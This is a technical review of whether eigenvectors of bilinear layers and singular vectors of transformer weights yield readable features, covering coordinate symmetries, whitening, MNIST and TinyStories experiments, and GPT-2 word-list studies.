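Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation vector by the root mean square of its entries before a layer reads it. Unlike uneven stretching, rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged. *ARO* (2026) describes how we can therefore rotate the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's function. Eigenvectors rotate with the coordinates, so they would be well defined if rotations were the only coordinate changes that preserved the function.

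RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if we keep these gains as separate parameters and they differ between coordinates, the only orthogonal changes of coordinates still allowed are reorderings and sign flips. Absorbing the gains into the next weight matrix allows rotations again, but in different coordinates. This leaves at least two reasonable choices of coordinates for computing eigenvectors. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains, the interaction matrix is Q for the vector after the gains and ΓQΓ for the vector before them, and the two matrices generally have different eigenvectors.

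*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that we can multiply an attention head's value matrix by any invertible matrix if we multiply the head's output matrix by the inverse. This can change the singular vectors of either matrix, but it doesn't change the product of the two matrices or the product's singular vectors.

Weight decay reduces this freedom. If two successive weights both equal 1 and we scale the first by k and the second by 1/k, their product stays the same, but the penalty k² + 1/k² is smallest when k is 1 or −1. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) points out that the penalty on a whole matrix stays the same under rotations but not under invertible maps in general.

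In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) worked out what this means for a simple recommendation model that multiplies two matrices. When the penalty applied only to the product, they could rescale the model so that every pair of different items had a cosine of zero, without changing any prediction. When it applied to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the cosines were unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that cosines are meaningful if training forces the vectors to have length one, but agrees that normalising them after training doesn't solve the problem.

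Even without weight decay, the training algorithm may lead to some coordinates more than others. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained two matrices in sequence to copy their input, using noisy examples. Any invertible first matrix A gives a perfect solution if the second is its inverse, which is the freedom to choose D. But stochastic gradient descent converged to solutions where AᵀA was close to the square root of the noise covariance, as their theory predicted. If the noise variance is 16 times as large in one direction as in another, A stretches the first direction twice as much. Weight decay reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it.

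So training does select an inner product here, but that inner product reflects the noise in the labels and has nothing to do with features, since every solution computes the same function. The main weakness of all these replies seems to be that even if one inner product is special to the network, features need not be perpendicular under it.

The optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, treats rotated copies of the same network differently. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that started out identical except for a rotation inside each attention head. The two copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam their query-key matrices ended up differing by 56% of their size. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, had already found that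 individual coordinates in trained transformers are special in a way the architecture doesn't explain, and tentatively attributed this to Adam. These findings are a reason to study the coordinate axes rather than the eigenvectors.

### Whitening

Cain suggests using the data to fix the coordinates. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the data. Whitening replaces x with

y = Σ^(−½)x

so that the average of yyᵀ is the identity matrix and the activations are equally spread out in every direction. In his digit network, the eigenvalues of Σ ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening, and all were very close to 1 afterwards. The interaction matrix becomes Σ^(½)QΣ^(½). Whatever coordinates we start from, the result is the same up to a rotation, so this does settle the choice.

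Being perpendicular also acquires a concrete meaning. In whitened coordinates, the directions a and b are perpendicular exactly when the average of (a·x)(b·x) over the data is zero. If that holds for the two features in 3aaᵀ + bbᵀ, both are eigenvectors after whitening. (They could still tie if the stronger feature varies less.)

But it may well not hold. Suppose every input is x = pa + qb, where p and q are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. With a and b 60° apart, the layer measures a·x = p + q/2 and b·x = p/2 + q. The average product of these is 1, and whitening raises the cosine between a and b from 0.5 to 0.8. The second eigenvector is then about 61° from b, compared with 40° before. Whitening makes the features perpendicular as inputs, but it increases the overlap between a and b, the directions along which the layer measures its input.

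A related proposal whitens with a language model's output vectors, one for each token, instead of its activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports evidence that under this "causal inner product", concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested in 17 models whether this inner product helps carry concepts from one language to another. It beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of cases, and a control with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat it in 51.0%, so the choice of eigenvectors made no detectable difference to this task.

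Changing the inner product cannot separate features that a layer has already merged. If the layer has merged features a and b into (a + b)(a + b)ᵀ, then by Sylvester's law this matrix has exactly one positive eigenvalue in any coordinates, and the rest are zero. Whitening makes a and b perpendicular if they never occur together, because (a·x)(b·x) is then zero on every input, but the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue still lies along their sum. We could only discover that it represents two features by looking at the inputs that activate it and noticing that they fall into two groups.

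## How readable are the eigenvectors of trained bilinear networks?

Pearce and colleagues ran most of the direct tests, starting with image classifiers, most of which have a single bilinear layer. They trained some on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and others on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then displayed the eigenvectors for each class as images.

Many of the leading images are easy to recognise. In the group's earlier paper, the eigenvectors for 0, 2, 3 and 6 look like whole digits, while those for 4 and 5 look like parts of digits. The clothing eigenvectors pick out details such as necklines and sleeves. The images are slightly easier to recognise because Pearce and colleagues sorted them by average activation instead of eigenvalue. They note that this order favours complete digits, which overlap more with the inputs.

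The later paper sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and examines more of them. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. This is a sensible way to recognise a 5, but the first pair may not be two features. Two strokes at nearby heights overlap, so a network that added up its squared responses to each stroke would have the sum and difference of the strokes as eigenvectors.

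The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive. One for the digit 5 shows an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 would have its horizontal stroke. They often make more sense as evidence for another digit. For example, the leading negative eigenvector for 4 shows a stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9. Negative eigenvectors can also determine which digit the network chooses. When Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network chose correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

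Even a clear image can be misleading. Some eigenvectors for the digit 1 respond most strongly to 4s, and others combine 1s with different slants. Someone who labelled an eigenvector of the first kind "1" from its image would predict the wrong inputs. The claim that the images are readable also rests on the researchers' own inspection, not on a test of whether other people could use the images to predict what the network does.

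### Stability and regularisation

Cosine similarity between runs is easier to measure than readability. When the group trained five classifiers of the same size from different random starts, the top eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the size. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels would typically have a similarity of about 0.03, but that is a weak baseline because any two images of a 3 share many pixels. In the earlier paper, roughly the first five positive eigenvectors for each digit matched eigenvectors from another run with a similarity of around 0.9. The top eigenvectors of a classifier with 300 dimensions still had matches in classifiers with 30, with similarities of 0.5 to 0.6.

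So the leading eigenvectors aren't specific to one training run. But this doesn't show that each one is a single feature, since every run could mix the same features in the same way.

Few of the eigenvectors matter. Keeping only ten per digit lowers accuracy by less than 1% and leaves a reader about 100 images to examine instead of 3,000. As Pearce and colleagues kept more eigenvectors, the loss of accuracy shrank roughly exponentially.

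The clean images depend on two kinds of regularisation, random noise and weight decay. Adding noise to every layer's input, with a third of that input's standard deviation, removed the large values at edge pixels and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay smoothed the remaining speckle but cancelled the gain in accuracy. Many different sets of weights perform equally well on digits, and regularisation seems to select ones that are easier to read.

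The later paper's main text reports that more noise gives a spectrum of lower rank, meaning fewer important eigenvalues, but an appendix reports the opposite. The appendix measures the effective number of eigenvalues by dividing the square of the sum of their absolute values by the sum of their squares. For eigenvalues of 3 and −2 this gives 25/13 ≈ 1.9, and for 3 and −0.1 it gives about 1.1. By this measure, weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors. Noise increased the number but made each eigenvector use fewer pixels, so there are more images to read, though each one is clearer.

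Pearce and colleagues also tried dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off units, but it had little effect on the eigenvectors. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels made the eigenvectors smoother but didn't remove the artefacts. It also raised the rank, and the same pattern appeared at different positions in several eigenvectors.

### A task with a known answer

Stephen Casper's challenge, which uses a handwritten 1 and its photographic negative, is the only one of these image tests with a known correct answer, and one eigenvector contained the rule. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had already solved the challenge on Casper's original network, but they needed several methods, the training data and a hint. Pearce's group needed only the weights, although they had to train their own bilinear network because eigendecomposition doesn't apply to the original.

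The task suits the method unusually well. If we measure brightness from mid-grey, the photographic negative of an image is the image multiplied by −1, so the whole rule amounts to a threshold on one squared term. The eigenvector therefore has no second feature to mix with. The smaller eigenvectors were not part of the rule. One penalised diagonal strokes, which the group attributes to overfitting, and stronger regularisation removed these eigenvectors.

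### Words instead of pictures

An eigenvector in a language model can't be viewed as an image, so Pearce and colleagues collected the passages that activated each eigenvector most strongly and marked how much each token contributed. They therefore used data to label eigenvectors that they had computed from the weights.

They used a one-layer transformer with about 22 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They first decomposed the output direction for the word "swim", but the eigenvectors mostly reflected grammar that would suit any verb. So they subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", and decomposed the difference. The results were more specific:

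| Eigenvector for "swim" | What activates it most |
|---|---|
| First positive | "love to", or putting on clothes, in stories near water |
| Fourth positive | Aquatic animals as the subject |
| First negative | Other words related to swimming |
| Second negative | Water without swimming, such as rain, puddles and baths |

The group describes the eigenvectors as mostly monosemantic but calls the first positive one somewhat polysemantic. That eigenvector responds to "love to" because a verb should follow, and to putting on clothes because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit". The immediate context usually involves only one of these, so training put little pressure on the network to separate them.

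The first negative eigenvector lowers the score for "swim" when swimming has already come up, which seems backwards. The group found similar eigenvectors for other words. They suggest that attention already predicts "swim" from the earlier mention of swimming, and that the MLP cancels this crude guess in favour of a more precise one. If that's right, the eigenvector can be understood only together with attention.

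The same model also contained interactions that were readable without eigenvectors, because each input was a token and so already had a name. Since the model had only one layer, the group could calculate from the weights how an earlier token, passed on by an attention head, interacts with the current token to predict the next one. For predicting a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest interactions through one head paired a verb of speech, such as "say" or "shout", with a comma or colon.

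### Low rank and readability

For larger models, Pearce and colleagues tested how many eigenvectors are needed to predict an output feature. They used a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on TinyStories and two others, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. They took the output directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of an MLP layer about two thirds of the way through each model. For each feature, they correlated the contribution of the top eigenvectors with the feature's activation.

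A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These figures cover only inputs where the feature was active, and correlations on other inputs were generally lower. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, about 42% for 0.65 and 56% for 0.75.

Two directions out of several hundred to a thousand account for much of the variation, so the computation behind many features is close to low-rank. But the correlation doesn't measure how interpretable the two directions are. The two eigenvectors of an AND gate reproduce its output with a correlation of 1, even though each mixes the two inputs, as in the negation circuit.

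The correlation also depends on the autoencoder. The group trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The transformer's weights did not change, so the whole improvement came from the choice of output directions. Longer training may have found directions closer to what the layer computes. Measuring the correlation for random output directions would show how much of the low rank belongs to the layer in general.

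Pearce and colleagues claim only that low-rank structure potentially makes interpretation easier. They expect orthogonality to make the eigenvectors of high-rank spectra harder to interpret. The classifier trained on shifted digits is a mild example, since its rank rose and its eigenvectors repeated the same pattern.

### More than one layer

With two bilinear layers, an eigenvector of the second layer is a direction in the first layer's output, so it has no direct meaning in terms of pixels. But we can use it as the output direction u for the first layer and decompose again. If h is the first layer's output and q is a second-layer eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, its contribution is

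λ(q·h)² = λ[μ₁(p₁·x)² + μ₂(p₂·x)² + …]²

where the p's are first-layer eigenvectors and the μ's are their eigenvalues. Another second-layer eigenvector would have its own set of p's. The result is a tree that branches once per layer.

Pearce and colleagues point out that the number of branches grows exponentially with depth. With 300 dimensions, each digit has 300 second-layer eigenvectors and 90,000 first-layer ones. A third layer would bring the total to 27 million, and six layers with 512 dimensions would have about 18 quadrillion, ignoring attention. Perhaps only a few branches matter. But the guarantees are also weaker here, because the outer square multiplies the first-layer terms together, so eigenvectors that were independent in the first layer interact in the second.

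The group decomposed a two-layer digit classifier this way. The second layer typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue per digit. For the digit 6, these led back to four sets of images:

| Second-layer eigenvalue | First-layer eigenvalues | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Sharp strokes of a 6 |
| Positive | Negative | Vague shapes unlike a 6 |
| Negative | Positive | Sharp strokes unlike a 6 |
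| Negative | Negative | Vague shapes like a 6 |

They suggest that this separates real 6s from lookalikes. A lookalike would match the vague 6 in the last row, which lowers the score, but not the sharp strokes in the first row. The idea is plausible, but squaring complicates it. A strong match to the vague shapes in the second row makes the bracket negative, and squaring makes it positive, so that match alone would raise the score for 6.

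In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid expanding the tree by processing each layer only once, which works because every branch at a given depth uses the same layer. Starting from the input, they make each layer's output directions orthonormal and pass any uneven stretching on to the next layer. This fixes the coordinates inside the network up to a rotation. Then, working back from the output, they calculate how much the rest of the network uses each hidden direction, and take the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. The computation grows linearly with the number of layers, but with the fourth power of the width.

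They tested this on a classifier with three bilinear layers and 256 hidden dimensions, trained on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Singular value decomposition of each layer separately did not reveal this structure. The four connections between layers had an effective dimension of 83 to 229 by that method, compared with 2 to 13 when the calculation took the whole network into account.

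The leading eigenvector for each digit looked like a typical example of it, and the second usually showed its most important stroke. The negative eigenvectors were again slightly harder to interpret. These images were possible only because the first two layers were mostly linear, which made the network effectively shallower. About 90% of the size of those layers' interactions involved the constant input that carries the biases, and multiplying by a constant is linear. The group could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if the earlier layers were ordinary matrices. They expect deeper models, with more interactions across layers, to be harder to interpret.

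More recent work on deep bilinear networks compares them as wholes. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define a cosine similarity between two networks that they can calculate from the weights, including the weights of a modified attention layer. It equals 1 exactly when the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. For single outputs xᵀQx and xᵀRx, it is based on the average product of the outputs over standard normal inputs:

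tr(Q)tr(R) + 2tr(QR)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Take the outputs p² + q² and (p + q)² from the previous section, which agree on every input where the two features never occur together. Their similarity is 8/√(8 × 12) ≈ 0.82, so the measure reveals a difference that no test on such data could show.

In one experiment, the group trained a house-number classifier to label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images didn't reveal the change, but the new measure detected it and traced it to the output for 9. However, a similarity score doesn't show what the network learned. In their work on bilinear autoencoders, Dooms and colleagues propose looking less for isolated readable directions and more for understandable interactions.

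### Approximating ordinary networks

Most networks are not bilinear. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the quadratic function that best matches a standard MLP layer when its inputs follow a normal distribution. Each output of this quadratic has an interaction matrix, which has eigenvectors just as in a bilinear network.

For an MNIST classifier with one ReLU layer, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs on artificial digits, which were drawn from normal distributions with the same means and covariances as the real classes. The full formula would have required a matrix with about 95 billion entries, so the approximation started from a simplified version of the formula and was refined by gradient descent.

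The figure is less surprising than it sounds. For one ReLU unit with a standard normal input z, the best quadratic, about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z², explains 96.7% of the variance, so much of the agreement may come from the shape of ReLU. The unexplained few per cent includes all interactions among three or more inputs, which could matter on unusual images. Still, the approximations reflect what the network uses. When Belrose and Rigg chose four directions from the corresponding linear approximation and removed them from every image, the ReLU network's accuracy fell below 50%.

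They also tracked the top eigenvector for the digit 3 during a very long training run. It began as noise, looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, and later developed artefacts as the network overfitted. The eigenvectors were orthogonal throughout the run, even when they weren't readable.

Another option is to keep a nonlinear gate that is close to bilinear. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* computes eigenvectors from W and V as if the gate had no activation function. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a true bilinear layer, and they again looked like digits and clothes. But the activation function turns an input of 1 into 0.66 and an input of 4 into 1.33, so the eigenvectors no longer add up exactly to the layer's output.

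### What bilinear layers cost, and what they learn

The table combines results from three of the papers above to show how much worse bilinear layers perform. Lower values are better for loss and perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text).

| Task and measure | Bilinear | SwiGLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, loss after equal data | 1.337 | 1.321 | 1.332 |
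| Children's stories, perplexity | 7.80 | 7.73 | 7.65 |
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Clothing, accuracy | 84.6% | 86.8% | 84.2% |
| House numbers, three layers, accuracy | 85.4% | – | 87.3% |

The first row comes from Pearce and colleagues, the next three from the paper on the modified gate, and the last from Dooms and colleagues. All the ReLU networks are gated except the one for house numbers. In the first comparison, SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but only slightly less training time.

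Logan Riggs trained larger language models, with about 500 million parameters, for *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well. When the attention layers were also replaced with a bilinear version, the model needed about 4% more data. Riggs estimates that the real difference is between 15% worse and 10% better, because the hyperparameters and code speed were not equally well tuned for both versions.

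The TinyLlama experiments suggest that fine-tuning can make a pretrained model's layers bilinear. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes instead that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch, and notes that deployed models still use gates with nonlinear activations. In the later TinyLlama experiment, Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the activation function during the first 120 million tokens of fine-tuning and continued for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its activation function, and the gap was still shrinking.

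Multiplication may lead a network to learn parts that are easier to separate. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compute the sum of two functions, one combining inputs x₁ and x₂ and the other combining x₂ and x₃. In the bilinear network, each active hidden unit specialised in one function, so the group could remove units to erase almost all of the first function while keeping over 90% of the second. In a ReLU network, most units contributed to both functions, so erasing one damaged the other.

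Nema and colleagues also trained networks to move one step around a circle of 400 positions, then applied the learned step repeatedly. The bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps, and SwiGLU and another gated network did so for nearly as long, while networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid failed within ten. So the advantage doesn't seem to require exact bilinearity. The tasks all had a clear algebraic structure, and they caution that the results may not carry over to images or open-ended tasks.

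Their theoretical argument shows why parts that are learned separately may still be hard to interpret. Under idealised training from small weights, an interaction matrix approaches its target one singular component at a time, without interference between components. These components of the target matrix are orthogonal even when the features that make it up overlap. If the target is aaᵀ + bbᵀ, where a and b are overlapping features of equal strength, the network independently learns a + b and a − b rather than a and b.

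## How readable are the singular vectors of ordinary transformers?

Most language models have no bilinear layers, so their MLPs have no interaction matrices to diagonalise, but all their weight matrices have singular vectors. In a transformer, many of these are directions in the residual stream, where the model also builds up its prediction of the next token. We can therefore translate these vectors into words without running the model.

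*The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*, a 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that the singular vectors of GPT-2's weights are readable. Millidge and Black multiplied each singular vector by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token, and read the highest-scoring tokens.

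Many of the lists had an obvious theme. One attention head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers dealt with reading, writing and media. The second singular vector of its value-output matrix gave words about writing, the third and fourth gave words about recordings, the fifth and sixth about journals and newspapers, and the seventh about social media. The MLP matrices gave similar lists, on topics such as politics and online business. In the later layers, Millidge and Black judged about 70–80% of the 50 leading singular vectors to be highly interpretable. By contrast, most individual neurons seemed polysemantic to them.

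As a control, they repeated the procedure on random Gaussian matrices and found no themes, so the themes come from training. But the control doesn't show that singular vectors are the best directions to read, because other directions in the same trained matrix might also give themed lists. Testing this would require rotating the trained matrix's singular vectors and reading the results. One commenter on the post pointed out that singular value decomposition gives readable dimensions when applied to a table of how often words occur in documents. Themed lists can therefore reflect simple statistics about which words occur together.

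### What a list of words can hide

Suppose a matrix writes two features of equal strength, a for dogs and b for cats, in response to two perpendicular inputs. If a and b are 60° apart, the output singular vectors lie along a + b and a − b. Suppose also that the unembedding vectors for "dog" and "puppy" point along a, and those for "cat" and "kitten" along b. The token scores are then:

| Singular vector | "dog", "puppy" | "cat", "kitten" | Likely label |
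|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.87 | 0.87 | Pets |
| a − b | 0.50 | −0.50 | Dogs at one end, cats at the other |

All of these lists look coherent, although neither vector is one of the two features. If b had been about taxes, the first list would have mixed dogs and taxes, and a reader would have rejected it. A reader can therefore use a word list to spot a mixture of unrelated features, but may mistake a mixture of related features for one broader feature.

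Reading both ends of each vector makes this more likely. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and Millidge and Black found that the two ends usually had related but different themes, and sometimes opposite ones, such as fire and ice. They attribute the opposites to the two concepts rarely occurring together. This is plausible, but the difference of two overlapping features would produce the same pattern.

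The top tokens also describe only part of a vector. When Millidge and Black tried to recover a singular vector from its top tokens, the result had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the original, so it captured about a quarter of the original's squared length. They were unsure of the cause, though some of the loss may come from translating into tokens and back.

### Removing "fire"

Millidge and Black also tested whether the vectors affect the model's predictions. They took a singular vector about fire from another head in layer 22, subtracted its rank-one piece from the head's value-output matrix, and gave the model a prompt whose next word was very likely to be "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they removed other singular vectors from the same head, and it rose when they removed a vector about ice.

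This is causal evidence, but the word list already predicts much of the result. Removing a piece subtracts some multiple of its output vector v, so the direct effect on the score for "fire" is proportional to the dot product of v with the unembedding vector for "fire". The same dot product put "fire" on the list. The experiment also shows that the prompt activates the vector and that the remaining layers don't cancel the effect.

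A mixture could pass this test too. In the example with dogs and cats, suppose the input calls for "dog", so the matrix writes a. The piece along a + b provides 75% of the score for "dog" and the piece along a − b provides 25%. Removing a + b would lower that score more than removing a − b, and someone might take this as confirmation that a + b is the dog feature.

Removing a single vector rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attribute this to processing being spread across many layers and heads.

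### Labels by hand and by machine

To get beyond examples, Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 singular vectors of the MLP matrix in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. The 960 judgements took about six hours, or a little over 20 seconds each. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected clearly polysemantic vectors, and noted that because such vectors exist, singular vectors can't all be pure features.

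They then asked GPT-3 to label the first 30 singular vectors of every MLP matrix in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. They checked each label with a second prompt and counted a vector as interpretable only if the two results agreed. By this measure, about 70–80% of the vectors in each model were interpretable. (This happens to match their estimate for the later layers, but it covers all layers and comes from a different judge.) The share typically rose from 40–50% in the early layers to 80–90% in the later ones.

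Manual inspection and automatic labeling gave different results for which singular vectors were readable. In the manual inspection, the first vector was usually uninterpretable, the middle ones were the clearest, and the later ones became harder to read. The automatic labels showed no such pattern across the 30 vectors. Millidge and Black call this difference a major inconsistency.

The prompt given to GPT-3 may explain part of it. One of its worked examples was a list of 15 very common tokens, including "the", "and", a comma and a bracket, with the answer that most of these words are prepositions, though only 5 are. The first singular vector usually produces this kind of list, so GPT-3 had an example of how to give it a positive label.

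Another worked example listed "puppy", "dogs", "kitten", "cat" and "veterinarian", and gave the answer that most of the words relate to animals. By this example, a singular vector that mixed a dog feature with a cat feature should get a single label. Millidge and Black also warn that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and that the second prompt only partly corrected this.

Later work relies less on a reader's impression of a word list. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) proposes high kurtosis in a vector's token scores as a sign that the vector represents one concept. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens' scores are far from the rest. Mixing unrelated features lowers it. If two independent sets of scores have the same variance and the same excess kurtosis (the amount above that of a normal distribution), adding them in equal parts halves the excess.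 But related features give high scores to many of the same tokens, so mixing them may barely lower kurtosis.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) interprets singular vectors using text instead of token scores. It takes the top three singular vectors of each attention head's matrices and generates a separate explanation for each end of each vector, using the 16 examples with the highest activations in 5 million tokens of text. It then tests whether the explanation distinguishes 8 activating examples from 20 random ones that don't activate the vector. This test would catch a label that fits the word list but not the vector's behaviour. "Pets" would still pass as a label for a + b, because the vector does respond to both dogs and cats. The test doesn't show whether the network represents dogs and cats separately.

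### First vectors, early layers and query-key matrices

The top singular vector of a matrix is often the least informative. In GPT-2 medium, it usually had the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. A group that had decomposed the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, replied to the post with a similar finding. Their top direction tended to represent a texture, like fur, that many classes of images share. This is probably because features that most inputs share make up a large part of the activations, so a matrix may have a large singular value for them even if they do little to distinguish one input from another.

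Very weak singular vectors were also hard to read. In the MLP matrices, the themes had disappeared by about the hundredth vector out of 1,024, so even in the layers that gave the best results, around nine tenths of the components had no recognisable theme.

Readability also depends on the layer. Judged by hand, most of the MLP singular vectors before about layer 5 were uninterpretable, and the clearest were in layers 15 to 22. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) found the same trend in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. None of the value-output matrices in the first layer had interpretable singular vectors. Only one in the sixth layer did, and its vectors were associated with terms from politics and chemistry. In the last layer, nine of the 12 heads were interpretable. One head connected jobs and industries, for example by reading "Dairy" and writing "USDA"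 (the US Department of Agriculture).

Molina's evidence also comes from inspecting word lists, and his method is biased towards readable ones. Each singular vector has two possible signs, and he chose the one that brought the output vector closest to some token's embedding.

The trend may be due as much to the translation into tokens as to the weights. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says the main limitation of this translation is that it assumes vectors inside the model use the same space as the output vocabulary. This is reasonable for late layers, whose output goes into the unembedding matrix with little further processing. An early layer may produce something for the next layer to use, so its singular vectors could be meaningful without resembling any word. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) avoids the assumption by decomposing the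 unembedding matrix itself, whose output singular vectors already have one entry per token, but this describes only the model's last step.

Millidge and Black found the lists from query-key matrices much less readable than those from value-output matrices. They suggest that attention often depends on position or syntax instead of meaning. For example, a head that looks for whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token has to work for every token, so no particular list of words would describe it. Molina found that some query-key pairs in the first layer made sense, such as one linking "Video" and "minutes" with "Nikon" and "camera", but in the last layer only the query side had clear themes.

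### Which directions does a task need?

If word lists are unreliable, we can instead ask which singular vectors the model needs for a particular task. Ahmad and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small by decomposing its query-key, value-output and MLP matrices and giving each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. With the weights frozen, they trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while using as few directions as possible. In the value-output and MLP matrices, masked directions carried activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, so the remaining directions had to carry the information that determined the correct answer.

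The three standard tasks were working out which of two people receives something, completing a range of numbers with a larger number, and choosing a pronoun that matches a name. "Exact match" in the table is the share of examples where the masked model made the same prediction as the original.

| Task | Directions removed | Exact match | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
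| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.33 | – | – |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A few per cent of the directions are nearly enough to choose the right pronoun. The greater-than result falls short of the claim that removing over 95% of the directions had "minimal impact", since the two models agreed on only a third of the examples. Exact match is a strict measure for this task, because any larger number is correct. But the model's probabilities for the next token also changed slightly more than in the other two tasks.

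The learned masks preserved the model's predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping a random set. So a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance for a task. But the comparison only used singular vectors, so it doesn't show whether they are better than other directions. If a task depended on two features, a and b, and the singular vectors mixed them as a + b and a − b, the masks could keep both vectors and reproduce the output perfectly. One could test whether singular vectors are special by training the same masks on a rotated set of directions and checking whether they need to keep more of them.

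Ahmad's group then interpreted individual directions in head 6 of layer 9, which helps identify the right name in the indirect-object task. Activation along the seventh direction averaged +3.52 for names and −4.44 for action words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th direction also responded to names, more strongly at the first mention than at the second (5.22 and then 2.07 for "Kevin" in one prompt). The top direction responded to the first token of any prompt, with an activation 20 to 25 times that of later tokens.

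They describe these as distinct operations that the head carries out side by side. But two of the three directions respond to names, so those two could also be parts of one feature that the decomposition split. The prompts were short sentences of similar form, so "capitalised words versus past-tense verbs" might describe the seventh direction just as well as "people versus actions".

The causal evidence is better for pronouns. Ahmad's group found directions that favour "he" or "she", and rescaling the activation along these directions could flip the model's choice every time. This shows that the directions control the choice, but they may also do other things. The group acknowledges that it has no formal justification for its central assumption, that singular directions correspond to interpretable and causally relevant parts of the computation.

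### When should singular vectors match features?

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) try to provide that justification for query-key matrices. They started with the toy model of superposition, where the features are known, and added an attention head. In one experiment, the model had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the query-key matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding two singular vectors pointed along the two features.

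The result also held when the head had to detect 20 pairs at once, with 100 features in 50 dimensions. Every feature in those pairs matched a singular vector. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so this was possible only because training had made those features perpendicular too. The model also had to reconstruct its inputs, and separating the important features from the rest reduced errors.

Franco and colleagues then prove what happens when the features are fixed and the head has to detect one pair. If the columns of X are the features that can occur in the query token, and x₁ is the one to detect, the trained matrix has rank one and its query-side singular vector lies along

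(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁

The formula gives the direction of x₁ when the features form a tight frame, meaning that XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Otherwise the direction can differ. Suppose the only two features are a = (1, 0) and b = (½, √3/2), which are 60° apart, and the head has to detect a. The formula gives a direction along (1, −0.58), which is 30° away from a and perpendicular to b. This direction is sensible because a head that reads along it responds to a but not to b. But someone who took the singular vector to be the feature would be off by 30°. Multiplying the vector by XXᵀ corrects the error, but that requires knowing the features, or at least XXᵀ.

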